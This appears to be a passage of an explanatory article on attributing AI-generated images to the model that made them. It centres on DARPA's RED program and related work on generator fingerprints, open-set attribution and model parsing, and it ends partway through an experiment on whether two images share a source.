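# Attributing synthetic media to the model that produced it: the problem posed by DARPA's RED program

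## What did DARPA's RED program ask for, and how does it relate to MediFor and SemaFor?

Generative models, or generators, are trained networks that produce new images or other media. Two families matter most for still images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real data. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. People often cannot distinguish the results from photographs, but generators tend to leave a fingerprint, a faint, regular trace that the network's operations produce unintentionally. The term comes from camera forensics. Small manufacturing flaws in a sensor mark every photograph the camera takes, and Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, found that GANs mark their images in a comparable way.

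In July 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked researchers for methods that work back from a deception to the tools used to make it. The effort was called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), and generated images were only part of its subject. DARPA already had two programs on faked media, Media Forensics (MediFor) and Semantic Forensics (SemaFor). Words such as "attribution" appear in all three, but not always with the same meaning.

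### Three tasks, one portrait

Suppose an investigator has a portrait of a woman from the profile of an account that spreads political rumours. Detection means deciding whether the portrait is a real photograph or a generated image. An investigator who learns that it was generated still knows little about who is behind the account.

Attribution means deciding which generator made the portrait. The simplest form, closed-set attribution, assumes that the source is on a list of known generators. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (Yu, Davis and Fritz, 2018) trained a classifier to label face images as real photographs or as the output of one of four named GANs. If the portrait came from one of those four, such as ProGAN, the classifier can identify it. If it came from a model released last week, the classifier must still choose one of its five labels, and the label will be wrong. Open-set attribution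 allows for unknown sources, so the investigator can at least learn that the generator is unfamiliar.

Model parsing can be applied to an unfamiliar generator. Asnani, Yin and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models* for inferring a generator's hyperparameters from its images alone. Hyperparameters are design choices, such as the number of layers or the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), rather than the weights that the model learns. For the portrait, model parsing might estimate about forty layers, a type of normalisation and an adversarial loss. Meta AI's *Reverse engineering generative models from a single deepfake image* (2021) compares this to recognising the parts of a car's engine by its sound, even if the car is new. The investigator still can't name the generator, but can compare the portrait with others. If two accounts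 use portraits whose inferred designs match closely, one generator may have made both, which is a reason to look for a coordinated campaign.

Asnani and colleagues present the tasks as increasingly difficult. This ordering makes sense because detection needs a binary answer and closed-set attribution needs one name from a list, while their version of model parsing needs 25 separate values for a model that was not in the system's training data.

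### What the call covered

RED's call covered the whole toolchain, DARPA's word for the sequence of tools and processes behind a deception. For the portrait, the toolchain would include the generator and any program that enlarged the face, retouched the background or compressed the file afterwards.

The official notice, DARPA-PA-19-03-09, survives in SAM Daily's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020). It covers falsified images, video, audio and text, as well as adversarial attacks on machine learning, in which someone alters an input so that a trained system reaches the wrong conclusion. DARPA grouped these together because people and machine-learning systems can both be deceived, and because in both cases the defender often knows neither the tools nor the adversary.

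Phase 1 was to produce algorithms that automatically identify the toolchains behind attacks. Phase 2 was to produce scalable databases of toolchains, which would support attribution and defence, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2020). An algorithm that extracts a signature from one image is of limited use until an analyst can search for the same signature in earlier cases, so DARPA wanted signatures that could be easily stored and searched.

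In the long term, DARPA hoped for techniques that need little or no prior knowledge of a particular toolchain, learn a new signature from a handful of attacks, group related attacks into families without human help, work across both media manipulation and attacks on machine learning, and scale to the volume of the internet. These goals call for open-set methods, since a classifier with a fixed list of generators meets almost none of them. DARPA did not expect the first projects to meet them all. According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks*, it asked for approaches that would generalise broadly and for roadmaps towards highly automated systems that could satisfy many of the long-term goals.

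### From the tool to the adversary

DARPA gave the example of an intelligence analyst reviewing a video that an attacker has altered, perhaps by changing a person's identity so that suspicion falls on somebody else. A RED system would isolate the altered material and check whether it has characteristics known from other deepfake algorithms. It would use the result to classify the attacker's tool as publicly available, modified from a public tool, or entirely new.

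DARPA then drew inferences about the person behind the tool. A slightly modified public toolchain could mean that the adversary is skilled enough to adapt existing software. Material of an unknown type that is unrelated to any earlier attack tool may point to a highly skilled adversary with significant resources. Such clues might also help the defender choose a countermeasure, since knowing a tool's family can mean knowing its weak points.

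The inference from tool to adversary is plausible, but it is weaker than the inference from image to tool. A toolchain is "unknown" only relative to the defender's database, so a gap in the records can be mistaken for a sophisticated opponent. Conclusions that seem to rest on Phase 1 therefore depend heavily on the quality of Phase 2. The reasoning also fails in the other direction, since a well-funded agency can choose a free public tool precisely because thousands of other people use it. DARPA claimed only that recovering the tools "may aid in identifying an adversary", and it warned that real toolchains may contain several tools, including some meant to obscure the deception.

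Researchers are still working on this step. *SHERLOC* (2026), a statistical framework for inferring an attacker's characteristics, treats RED as a research field with open questions about what an adversary's behaviour reveals, what stays ambiguous however good the analysis is, and which further information would resolve the ambiguity. In its experiments, the defender's prior knowledge substantially changed how much the defender could infer about the attacker. An analyst who already has a short list of suspects and knows their habits can therefore infer more from the same evidence than one who starts from nothing.

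### Dates, money and present state

Route Fifty dates the call to 1 July 2020, but the surviving copy of the notice is dated 10 July, perhaps because DARPA posted it more than once. Eight-page proposals were due on 30 July. This short timetable fits RED's status as an Artificial Intelligence Exploration opportunity, a type of small, fast call that DARPA issued under a single parent announcement, DARPA-PA-19-03.

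The notice and DARPA's web page give no award ceiling for RED. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Mitigations of Emergent Execution (AIMEE)* limited each award to $1,000,000 across both phases, as did Gamebreaker, a DARPA call on balance in video games. RED probably had a similar limit, but this is an inference from the parent announcement that all three calls share.

Matt Turek, who also ran SemaFor, was RED's program manager in 2020. Bruce Draper had taken over by May 2022, when DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed him as project lead. DARPA's own page, *RED*, still describes the aims in the present tense but gives no manager, end date or results. Neither a Phase 2 database nor a final report appears to be public, so readers have to rely on related academic papers to learn what the program achieved.

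### Attacks on machines and attacks on people

The fullest of these is *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a monograph by researchers at Michigan State University and Northeastern University. It takes its name and general aim from DARPA and divides the subject by victim. Machine-centric attacks mislead machine-learning models, while human-centric attacks, which include generated images, mislead people. The split follows DARPA's notice, which names both machine-learning techniques and humans as possible victims.

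In the machine-centric half, an attacker adds a perturbation *δ*, too small for a person to notice, to an image *x* so that a classifier mislabels the result *x′* = *x* + *δ*. Most defences try to detect *x′* or to resist it. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) takes on the harder task of recovering *δ*, and with it the true class of the image and the regions that the attack exploited, given only *x′* and the classifier or a substitute for it. It trains a denoising network to estimate the clean image, then subtracts this estimate from *x′* to estimate *δ*.

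With plain denoising, the classifier gave the cleaned image the same label as the true original in only 42.8% of cases, because a reconstruction can closely match the original's pixels and still lose features the classifier uses. Gong and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss, which penalises the network when the classifier's predictions for the reconstructed images, clean and attacked, differ from its predictions for the real ones. This consistently improved results over denoising baselines across several attack methods.

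No such equation applies to a wholly generated portrait, because it has no clean original to subtract. The analyst must rely on whatever trace the generator left. For these human-centric attacks, Yao and colleagues cover model parsing and manipulation localisation, which marks the altered regions of an image. Their chapters deal only with images, although RED also concerns audio and text.

### MediFor and SemaFor

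By then, DARPA had experience with finding altered regions. MediFor, which began in 2016, built algorithms to detect manipulation in images and video. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, Turek says that many detectors each scored an item's digital integrity (whether the pixels fit together), physical integrity (whether the light and shadows are consistent) or semantic integrity (whether the content agrees with what else is known). Fusion algorithms then combined the scores into one number, so that an organisation could sort large volumes of media and look first at the items with the lowest integrity. About a year into SemaFor, Turek said that MediFor had largely ended the year before.

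SemaFor followed MediFor. DARPA opened the call in August 2019 and dates the start of the program to 2020. DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019) argued that purely statistical detection would not keep up with new generators, and that automated fakes often contain errors of meaning that a defender can exploit. SemaFor covered text and audio as well as images and video, and it added attribution and characterisation to detection. Characterisation means judging whether someone falsified the media maliciously.

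*Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, Turek's (2019) slides for prospective bidders, defines attribution as checking media against a purported source to see whether that source is correct. His example is a news story about a violent protest at the US Capitol, under the name of a reporter called Bob Smith. The attribution fails because Smith covers technology, the vocabulary suggests another author, and the news agency uses images in a different style. None of these checks identifies a generator, although the slides come close to that sense of attribution when they list the automatic identification of "unique source fingerprints" among the desired capabilities. A system could fully meet SemaFor's definition without helping the investigator identify which model produced the portrait.

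SemaFor was also much larger than RED, with four technical areas. One group of teams built the algorithms for detection, attribution and characterisation. A single team was to combine their scores and explain the evidence to analysts, and another was to run evaluations every eight months. A further group collected new kinds of falsification from the public state of the art and turned them into challenges. Turek also set numerical targets for detection and attribution. For both, the systems had to catch 80% of cases with a 10% false alarm rate in the first phase, and 90% with a 5% rate in the third. The comparison figure for attribution, 78% at 10% false alarms, came from camera identification. The public descriptions of RED contain no numerical targets, which makes its success harder to judge.

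As SemaFor neared its end, DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) announced a catalogue of open-source tools from the program and a public competition, the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluation (AI FORCE). Entrants had to distinguish fully synthetic images from authentic ones, some of which had been edited by ordinary means. This is detection, the easiest of the three tasks, although the edited photographs make it harder. SemaFor ended in September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) reported a research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes. The institute took over managing AI FORCE and was to award research grants at academic conferences.

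### What the acknowledgements show

DARPA presents SemaFor as the successor to MediFor, but doesn't place RED in that sequence. Its descriptions of RED don't mention either program, and its accounts of those programs don't mention RED. Turek had a role in both SemaFor and RED, and RED clearly overlaps with the earlier programs in subject, but neither fact establishes a formal connection. The papers' funding statements give firmer evidence, at least in part.

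Yu and colleagues state that MediFor partly funded their work on attributing images to GANs, under cooperative agreement FA87501620191. DARPA was thus funding research on identifying the generator before RED existed. It is less clear whether MediFor funded the paper by Marra and colleagues. Their preprint has no funding statement, but they report entering a 2018 challenge that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organised in the context of MediFor, in which teams had to sort 1,000 images into real and GAN-generated. In his slides, Turek also credits MediFor with image forensics work at the University of Naples, and Marra and colleagues were at the Federico II university there.

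RED very probably helped fund two papers on model parsing, although neither paper's acknowledgement names the program. Asnani and colleagues acknowledge partial DARPA support under agreement HR00112090131, held by Xiaoming Liu at Michigan State. They exclude the part of the paper that applies their method to deepfake detection, attribution and coordinated attacks, so the acknowledged support covers model parsing itself. A later paper, *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (2023), cites the same agreement and uses datasets named RED116 and RED140, which cover 116 and 140 generators. Liu also co-authored the 2024 monograph.

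## How is an image traced to the generator that made it?

Forensic examiners could trace photographs to individual cameras long before anyone needed to trace a generated image. They pass a photograph through a denoising filter, which smooths away the fine grain but keeps the scene, and subtract the result from the original. The difference, called the residual, contains traces of the scene as well as the sensor's marks. Only the sensor's marks stay the same from one photograph to the next, so averaging many residuals from one camera approximates the sensor's pattern. Examiners can then check whether the residual of a questioned photograph correlates with that pattern.

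### From camera noise to learned fingerprints

Marra and colleagues applied this procedure to GANs almost unchanged. For an image *Xᵢ* and a denoising filter *f*, the residual is *Rᵢ* = *Xᵢ* − *f*(*Xᵢ*). They assumed that *Rᵢ* = *F* + *Wᵢ*, where *F* is the generator's fingerprint, identical in every image, and *Wᵢ* is random noise. Averaging the residuals largely cancels the noise and leaves *F*. With two images the estimate was mostly noise, but with 512 it was a stable, almost periodic pattern.

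They built such a fingerprint for each of 20 GAN sources and two Nikon cameras, then assigned each new image to the source with the closest fingerprint. The assignments were correct 90.3% of the time. The clear exceptions were two StarGAN sources that shared one generator's weights, and such sources are still hard to tell apart.

Yu and colleagues replaced the hand-built residual with a classifier that learned which traces distinguish real photographs and the output of four GANs. On the same five labels, the classifier scored 99.43% on CelebA, a set of face images, and 98.58% on LSUN bedroom images, compared with 86.61% and 67.84% for the residual method. It also distinguished ten copies of ProGAN that differed only in the random seed used to start training, with 99.14% accuracy on faces, which shows that a fingerprint can be specific to a training run and not just to a model design.

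The learned fingerprint was also fragile. On faces from the ten ProGAN copies, added noise or JPEG compression cut accuracy to about 9%, no better than guessing. Further training on damaged images restored it to 93% for noise and 88% for compression.

These results concern small images from GANs that few people still use. The residual method is still in use, but its main assumption looks doubtful. Marra and colleagues assumed that the fingerprint is simply added to the image. Klier and Baier (2026), in *Boon or Bane*, tested this on images from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4, and found that the noise depended on brightness about as strongly as it does in smartphone photographs (a mean rank correlation of roughly −0.5 in both). A constant added pattern would show no such dependence. If the fingerprint varies with brightness too, a plain average mixes strong and weak copies of it. Their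 test doesn't separate the fingerprint from the rest of the residual, so it undermines the model *F* + *Wᵢ* but doesn't show what should replace it.

In practice the damage is small, because camera examiners already have a version of the comparison that multiplies the fingerprint by the brightness of the questioned image. Using that version and only three images per fingerprint, Klier and Baier got median match scores of about 60,600 for Firefly and 549,000 for ChatGPT 5. Examiners usually accept any score above 60. An anomaly in the corner pixels inflated these medians, but after cropping to the centre they were still about 3,400 and 85,000.

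Resolution was a much more serious limit. When the same generator made an image at a different size or shape, the score fell to the level of an unrelated smartphone photograph. Klier and Baier had only 150 test images from two generators, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. An examiner who uses this method needs a separate fingerprint for every resolution a generator offers.

### Raw-Patch Attribution

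Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, dispense with the denoising filter. Their method, Raw-Patch Attribution (RPA), cuts an image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, with some overlap at the edges if the size doesn't divide evenly. A network with 5.9 million parameters, small by current standards, takes the raw colour values of each patch *pᵢ* and returns one score for every candidate generator. RPA then adds up the scores and picks the generator *k* with the highest total:

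*ŷ* = argmaxₖ Σᵢ *wᵢ* *fₖ*(*pᵢ*)

Here *fₖ*(*pᵢ*) is the score of generator *k* on patch *i*, and the weight *wᵢ* is lower for overlapping patches so that every pixel counts equally. A 1024 by 1024 pixel image gives 256 patches. In the first of the two main tests, accuracy was 91.9% with one patch, or 0.4% of the image, and 98.2% with sixteen.

That test used *DRAGON* (Bertazzini, Shullani and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2.6 million images from 25 diffusion models, many of them closely related. Every model was given the same 1,000 subjects so that the content could not reveal the source. Some of the models are versions of others, distilled to need fewer denoising steps. Others are fine-tunes, which users made by further training an existing base model. The second dataset, OpenFake, covers 27 generators, including closed commercial ones, and contains in-the-wild images with mixed prompts,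 sizes and settings.

After training on 750 images per generator, RPA identified the source of 98.9% of the DRAGON images and 95.0% of the OpenFake images. The best of four rival methods, DE-FAKE, scored 62.0% and 57.3%, even though it also used the text prompt. USIA, a classifier on features from CLIP (a network that learned to match pictures with captions), scored 52.1% and 50.1%. The other two, LIDA and OCC-CLIP, scored 24% or less. The comparison somewhat favours RPA, since LIDA and OCC-CLIP are meant for cases with only a handful of examples. But RPA also beat DE-FAKE and USIA by a wide margin, and Livne and colleagues found CLIP features similarly weak when they fed them to their own classifier. A network trained to recognise the content of a picture tends to discard the faint texture that identifies its generator.

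CLIP features do much better when the candidate generators are fewer and less alike. *Face-trace* (Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini, 2026) used them to tell apart ten face generators, most of them separate products, with 98.33% accuracy. It shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes much of the fine texture, so its classifier probably relied partly on style, such as how a generator renders skin or light. Style is weaker evidence than a fingerprint because a user can change it with a prompt.

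Errors are most common between closely related generators. About 85% of RPA's mistakes fell within one model family or between neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion. *A Multi-View and Confusion-Guided Ensemble Framework for Robust Synthetic Image Attribution* (Qu, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a competition with ten face generators. The organisers had compressed, cropped, blurred or otherwise edited the test images without disclosing how. Qu combined four networks and scored 99.20%, but needed an extra classifier to separate Stable Diffusion 3 from 3.5.

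### Where the signal sits

To see which part of an image RPA uses, Livne and colleagues filtered out either the coarse structure or the fine detail before classification. The network identified the generator of 46.1% of the DRAGON images without the coarser half of the frequency range, and 13.8% without the finer half. Guessing would give 4%.

Filtering shows only that the fine detail matters, and a second experiment tested whether it is enough to determine the answer. They took the coarse part of a host image, *x*ₕ, and added the fine detail of a donor image from a known generator, *x*_d, at strength *α*:

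*x̃* = LPF(*x*ₕ) + *α* · HPF(*x*_d)

LPF and HPF are filters that keep the low and high frequencies, respectively. The host was a real photograph, a flat grey field or another generator's image. As *α* grew, the network more often attributed the image to the donor, whichever host was used. The effect was weaker but still present when the donor's detail was cut into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shuffled. The signal is therefore a local texture that hardly depends on what the picture shows. Someone who wants to mislead an analyst can also copy it from one image into another.

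Compression and blur destroy fine texture, so Livne and colleagues trained a second version of their network on damaged copies and tested it under JPEG compression, blur, resizing and cropping. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than a percentage point, to 98.0%. Accuracy declined gradually under all four kinds of damage, and heavy blur reduced it most. This version had learned to use coarser texture, and it still scored 83.3% without the finer half of the frequency range. However, they applied only one kind of damage at a time, and a picture that has passed through several social media accounts has usually suffered more than one.

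### Generators that are not on the list

All these scores come from closed-set tests. An open-set system usually labels an image "unknown" when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Livne and colleagues trained RPA on 17 OpenFake generators, held back the other ten, and repeated this with five random splits.

Their measure, AU-OSCR, is the area under the open-set classification rate curve. For every possible confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of known images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unseen images that it wrongly accepts. A perfect system scores 1. If confidence carried no information about whether an image was known or unseen, the score here would be a little under 0.5. RPA averaged 0.875.

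That sounds better than it is in use. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the rejection rates for unseen generators ranged from almost everything to almost nothing:

| Unseen generator | Images rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL Juggernaut (fine-tune) | 18% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| SDXL ToR (fine-tune) | 8% |
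| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

The rate averages about 52% over the five divisions. Infantino and colleagues, using a different network and different generators, rejected 48% of unseen images at a similar threshold. Both systems therefore accepted about half of the images they should have rejected, and attributed each of them to a generator that did not make it.

Livne and colleagues attribute the weakest results to fine-tuned models that inherit the fingerprint of a known related model. This fits the SDXL models and perhaps Midjourney 6, which they left off the list of known generators while keeping Midjourney 7 on it. It doesn't obviously explain DALL·E 3 or Grok 2, which have no related model on the list. The explanation is compatible with the finding that a different random seed is enough to change a fingerprint. A classifier trained on images from two related models can separate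 them, but to a classifier trained on only one, the other's images look like slightly unusual members of the same class.

Inheritance is more useful for grouping. When Livne and colleagues compared the average features of all 27 generators, seven of the eight Flux-family models fell on one branch. One of the seven was HiDream, which comes from outside the Flux line but reuses Flux's autoencoder, the component that turns a compressed representation into pixels. They also clustered images from the ten unseen generators without any labels. Their main result was seven clusters with an adjusted Rand index of 0.64, where 0 means chance agreement with the true sources and 1 means perfect agreement. This was the best result of the five divisions, which averaged 0.54. Most clusters were nearly pure, and the errors came from merging related generators. An investigator could therefore more safely conclude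 that two portraits came from the same model family than that they came from the same model.

Infantino and colleagues come closer to the system DARPA had in mind, which would learn new signatures as cases arrive. Their system stores rejected images until it has 700, clusters them, and treats a cluster as a new source if it is compact and has at least 300 members. In a trial with three new generators, it found all three. But clustering was much less accurate when images had been edited. The share of images that belonged to their cluster's dominant generator fell from 89% for untouched images to 47% after one edit and 29% after three. Because a new source needs at least 300 images, the method also suits large numbers of fakes better than a single portrait.

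### Adding a generator from a few examples

Once someone has identified a new generator, the system needs to learn to recognize it, preferably without full retraining. Livne and colleagues froze the RPA network and retrained only its last layer, which took about two minutes. With full training data for the ten new OpenFake generators, accuracy on those ten was 85.1%, while accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%.

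Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, treat the task as a search. Their method, LIDA, keeps a database of one to ten images from each generator and briefly adapts its network to that database. To suppress an image's content, LIDA keeps only the three lowest bits of each colour value, which contain small irregularities. It then gives the image the label of the most similar database entry. An analyst can add a generator by adding a few images, and can inspect the match behind each answer.

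LIDA's accuracy is modest. On nine classes from the GenImage dataset, it was right 40.4% of the time with one example per generator and 54.0% with ten. On a second dataset, WildFake, it reached 62.3% with ten, but only after Wang and colleagues had merged DALL-E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney into one class because their noise was too similar. An investigator would usually want to know which of those four made the image. On the same GenImage task, RPA's frozen network scored about 50% with one example and 72% with ten, so feature quality seems to matter more than the choice between searching and classifying.

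### Reconstruction with the candidate model

Other methods need very few example images but require part of the suspected generator. Most current diffusion models work on a compressed representation of an image, using an autoencoder made up of an encoder that compresses the image and a decoder that restores it. An image produced by a particular decoder should change little when it is run through the same autoencoder.

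Older methods such as LatentTracer search for the model input that best reproduces the image and measure the remaining error. With newer models this error is tiny for almost any image, so it no longer distinguishes the model's own images from others. *AEDR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead passes the image through the model's autoencoder twice and divides the first reconstruction error by the second. For the model's own images, the two errors are nearly equal and the ratio is close to 1. For an image from another source, the first pass brings it closer to what the decoder normally produces, so the second error is much smaller and the ratio is higher. AEDR then corrects the ratio for how uniform the image is and compares it with a threshold set using 500 of the model's own images.

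AEDR averaged 95.1% and LatentTracer 70.3% on pairs drawn from eight models. Without access to any autoencoder, RPA reached 99.5% on a reconstruction of the same benchmark. The methods differ even more in speed. Livne and colleagues timed LatentTracer at 24 seconds per image and AEDR at 0.27 seconds for two candidates, rising to 1.87 seconds for eight because AEDR must try each in turn. RPA took 2.8 milliseconds regardless of the number of candidates.

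Reconstruction also cannot tell apart candidate models that share an autoencoder, as roughly ten of the DRAGON models do. Outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model if the owner keeps the autoencoder private. The method is better suited to the owner, who may only want to know whether the company's own model made an image.

In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) try to determine whether an image came from DALL·E 3 without using the model's internals. Their first classifier performed poorly on images from generators that were not in its training data. They then added unlabelled images from the internet and treated them all as "not DALL·E 3", while capping the loss on the labelled images to prevent the classifier from classifying every image that way. This made it better at distinguishing DALL·E 3 images from those made by unseen generators such as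 Midjourney and Firefly.

### Weights or settings

Naming the generator is useful only if its fingerprint persists when a user changes the settings. Users of diffusion models can choose the number of denoising steps, the rule that spaces them (the scheduler), and how strictly the image should follow the prompt (the guidance scale). DRAGON has one default configuration per model, and nobody recorded the settings used for the OpenFake images. Livne and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell how much of the fingerprint comes from the model's weights and how much from these settings.

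They are somewhat reassured that a network trained on OpenFake, with a new last layer, identified 96.6% of the DRAGON images. This is weak evidence, because the new layer was trained on DRAGON images made with the same settings. The result shows that the features are general, but not that RPA would recognise a model run at twenty steps after learning it at fifty. The OpenFake score is slightly more encouraging because the test images were made with mixed settings, but the training images were just as mixed. However, Klier and Baier found that changing the resolution was enough to make a generator unrecognisable, at least with the residual method.

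## Can a generator's design be inferred from its images?

Earlier methods of reverse-engineering a neural network required access to the network or its hardware. Some researchers sent a network chosen inputs and studied the outputs, while others measured memory access, timing or electromagnetic emissions from the chip it ran on. An investigator who has only an image can do neither, so Asnani and colleagues designed model parsing to work from images alone. They tried to infer a short list of design choices, which is a more realistic target than the millions of weights in a typical network.

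### A dataset of known designs

The first version of their paper, from June 2021, covered 100 generators. The version published in a journal in 2023 uses RED116, which has 1,000 images from each of 116 generators. Of these, 81 are GANs, 13 are variational autoencoders (which learn to compress images and decode new ones), 11 are autoregressive models (which build an image piece by piece) and five are normalising flows (which turn noise into an image through reversible steps). The other six are adversarial attacks on real photographs, so they are not generators in the usual sense. Faces are the subject for 47 of the 116, and most of the rest produce handwritten digits or tiny pictures of objects.

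For each generator, Asnani and colleagues recorded 15 architecture parameters and 10 loss types. Nine of the architecture parameters are the numbers of layers in total, convolutional layers, fully connected layers, pooling layers, normalisation layers, filters, blocks, layers per block, and weights. The other six are the type of normalisation, the nonlinear functions used in the last layer and inside the blocks (two parameters), the method of upsampling (enlarging the image inside the network), whether the network uses skip connections, and whether it uses downsampling. A generator can use several of the loss types, which include pixel-by-pixel comparisons with real images, several ways of scoring a GAN against its second network, and cross-entropy, a classification loss.

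### From image to fingerprint

The system consists of two networks. The fingerprint estimation network takes an image and returns a fingerprint *F* of the same size. Nobody knows a generator's true fingerprint, so the network can't be trained against a correct answer. Asnani and colleagues instead wrote four constraints, each a training loss, based on what earlier studies had found about fingerprints. In these losses, 𝓕(*F*) is the Fourier transform of the fingerprint, which describes it as a sum of coarse and fine waves. *L* keeps only the low frequencies, and *H* keeps only the high ones.

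| Constraint | Loss | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | ‖*F*‖² | The fingerprint stays faint |
| Spectrum | ‖*L*(𝓕(*F*))‖² | Coarse structure disappears |
| Repetition | −max *H*(𝓕(*F*)) | A strong peak appears at some high frequency, as in a repeating pattern |
| Energy | ‖𝓕(*F*) − 𝓕(*F*)ᵀ‖² | Horizontal and vertical frequencies have similar strength |

The superscript T swaps the horizontal and vertical axes. Training minimises a weighted sum of the four losses together with the error in the predicted hyperparameters, so the fingerprint must also be useful for predicting the design. Fingerprints from one generator were more similar to each other than to those from other generators. Generators with similar architectures or losses also formed visible groups, which is some evidence that fingerprints reflect design.

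### From fingerprint to hyperparameters

The second network, the parsing network, estimates the 25 values from the fingerprint. Many generators have similar designs, so Asnani and colleagues first sorted them into clusters by their hyperparameters. For a numerical parameter, one part of the network predicts the average of the cluster that the generator seems to belong to. Another part predicts how far the generator deviates from that average, and the sum is the estimate. Separate classifiers predict the choices and loss types. Training gives extra weight to rare values because a classifier otherwise tends to pick the most common value every time.

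The number of layers shows how this works. The stated range is 5 to 95 layers, which the system rescales to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that the cluster prediction for the portrait is 0.40 and the deviation is 0.05. The estimate is then 0.45, and converting it back gives

5 + 0.45 × (95 − 5) = 45.5,

or about 45 layers. The average error that Asnani and colleagues report across all nine numerical parameters is 0.149. On the layer scale, this is about 13 layers, so an error of that size would put the true number near 32 or 59.

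An error that looks small on the rescaled range can be large in practice. One generator in RED116, SEAN, has 267 million weights, and no other has more than 95 million. On that scale, an error of 0.149 is about 40 million weights, more than most of the generators have in total. The layer range is also flawed, because four of the autoregressive models added after the first version fall outside it, with 1, 2, 105 and 105 layers.

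### Results on held-out generators

Asnani and colleagues ran four tests. In each, they held back 12 generators and trained on the other 104. They measured numerical parameters by L1 error, the average absolute difference between the predicted and true values on the rescaled range. For choices and losses they used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of predictions of a given value that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of true cases that the system finds):

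F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect F1 score is 1. The most useful baseline predicts each parameter's mean or most common value, regardless of the image. The last column gives the level that Asnani and colleagues suggest for practical use.

| Measure | Mean or commonest value | Their system | Level for practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 error, numerical architecture parameters | 0.164 | 0.149 | below 0.1 |
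| F1, architecture choices | 0.612 | 0.718 | above 0.9 |
| F1, loss types | 0.751 | 0.813 | above 0.9 |

The system clearly learned something about the choices, but its advantage on the numbers is small. On the layer scale, looking at the image reduces the error by little more than one layer. Meta AI, whose researchers co-wrote the paper, announced in 2021 that the method did substantially better than a baseline. That baseline shuffled the true values among the generators, which is much easier to beat than guessing the mean. On RED116, shuffling gives an L1 error of 0.184 and an architecture F1 of 0.529.

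The system looks better when measured by correlation. Its numerical predictions had a correlation of 0.744 with the true values, compared with 0.326 for guessing the mean. But part of the correlation probably reflects differences between parameters rather than between generators, because a nearly constant guess for each parameter could hardly reach 0.326 unless the calculation pooled different parameters.

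The clusters account for much of the gain. With a single parser, the L1 error was 0.161 and the architecture F1 was 0.607, about the same as guessing without the image. The fingerprint constraints mostly helped predict the numerical parameters. When Asnani and colleagues removed all four constraints, the L1 error rose to 0.170, but architecture F1 fell only to 0.700 and loss F1 to 0.800. Oddly, removing the magnitude constraint alone hurt both F1 scores more than removing all four.

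The paper's tables of true values show that 22 of the 48 held-out generators match at least one generator in the training data on all 15 architecture values. StyleGAN, for example, shares all 15 with ALAE and MSG-StyleGAN. For these 22, the system could succeed by recognising a similar generator and repeating its values. This could still help an investigator, but it is closer to identifying a generator's family than to inferring its design from an image, and it would fail on a new architecture.

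The two explanations are hard to separate using RED116 because its generators were published as finished packages and differ in many ways at once. *Fingerprints of Super Resolution Networks* (2024) used a better-controlled design to study networks that enlarge images. It trained 180 models with different combinations of architecture, enlargement factor, loss, training data and random seed, and added 25 models from earlier work. Because the five settings varied independently, a classifier could not infer the loss, for example, by recognising an architecture that usually came with it.

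### Faces and single images

Another experiment is relevant to portraits. Asnani and colleagues trained their system on 110 generators and tested it on six others that made either only faces or only other images. The system did better on the other images, with an L1 error of 0.082 and an architecture F1 of 0.832, against 0.118 and 0.712 for faces. They suggest that the non-face generators make poorer images and so leave more traces. If so, the designs of better generators should be harder to infer.

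When the training data contained no face generators, the error on faces rose to 0.213. The researchers had also tried to train a classifier to tell from a fingerprint whether the image showed a face, a digit or something else, but the training did not converge, and they concluded that fingerprints hold no information about content. If that is right, the higher error on faces is surprising. Face generators may have different designs from digit generators, in which case a system trained without them has few relevant examples. But the failure to train one small classifier is also weak evidence that the information is absent.

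The other experiment varied the number of images. With one image per generator, the L1 error was 0.215, or about 19 layers. That is worse than the 0.164 from guessing the mean, although the two figures come from different selections of generators. Averaging the predictions from ten images reduced the error to 0.151, and using 100 images reduced it to 0.145. With ten images, architecture F1 rose from 0.696 to 0.726, but loss F1 did not improve. An investigator would therefore do much better with ten images known to come from one source, but investigators are often still trying to find out whether images share a source.

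### Do two images share a source?

Parsed hyperparameters can help show whether two images came from the same generator even when the values are wrong, as long as the errors are consistent across that generator's images. Asnani and colleagues tested this by parsing pairs of images and measuring the cosine similarity of the results, which is close to 1 when two lists of values follow the same pattern. If the similarity exceeded a threshold, they judged that the same generator had made both images. They trained on 101 generators and tested on 15 of those and 15 new ones.

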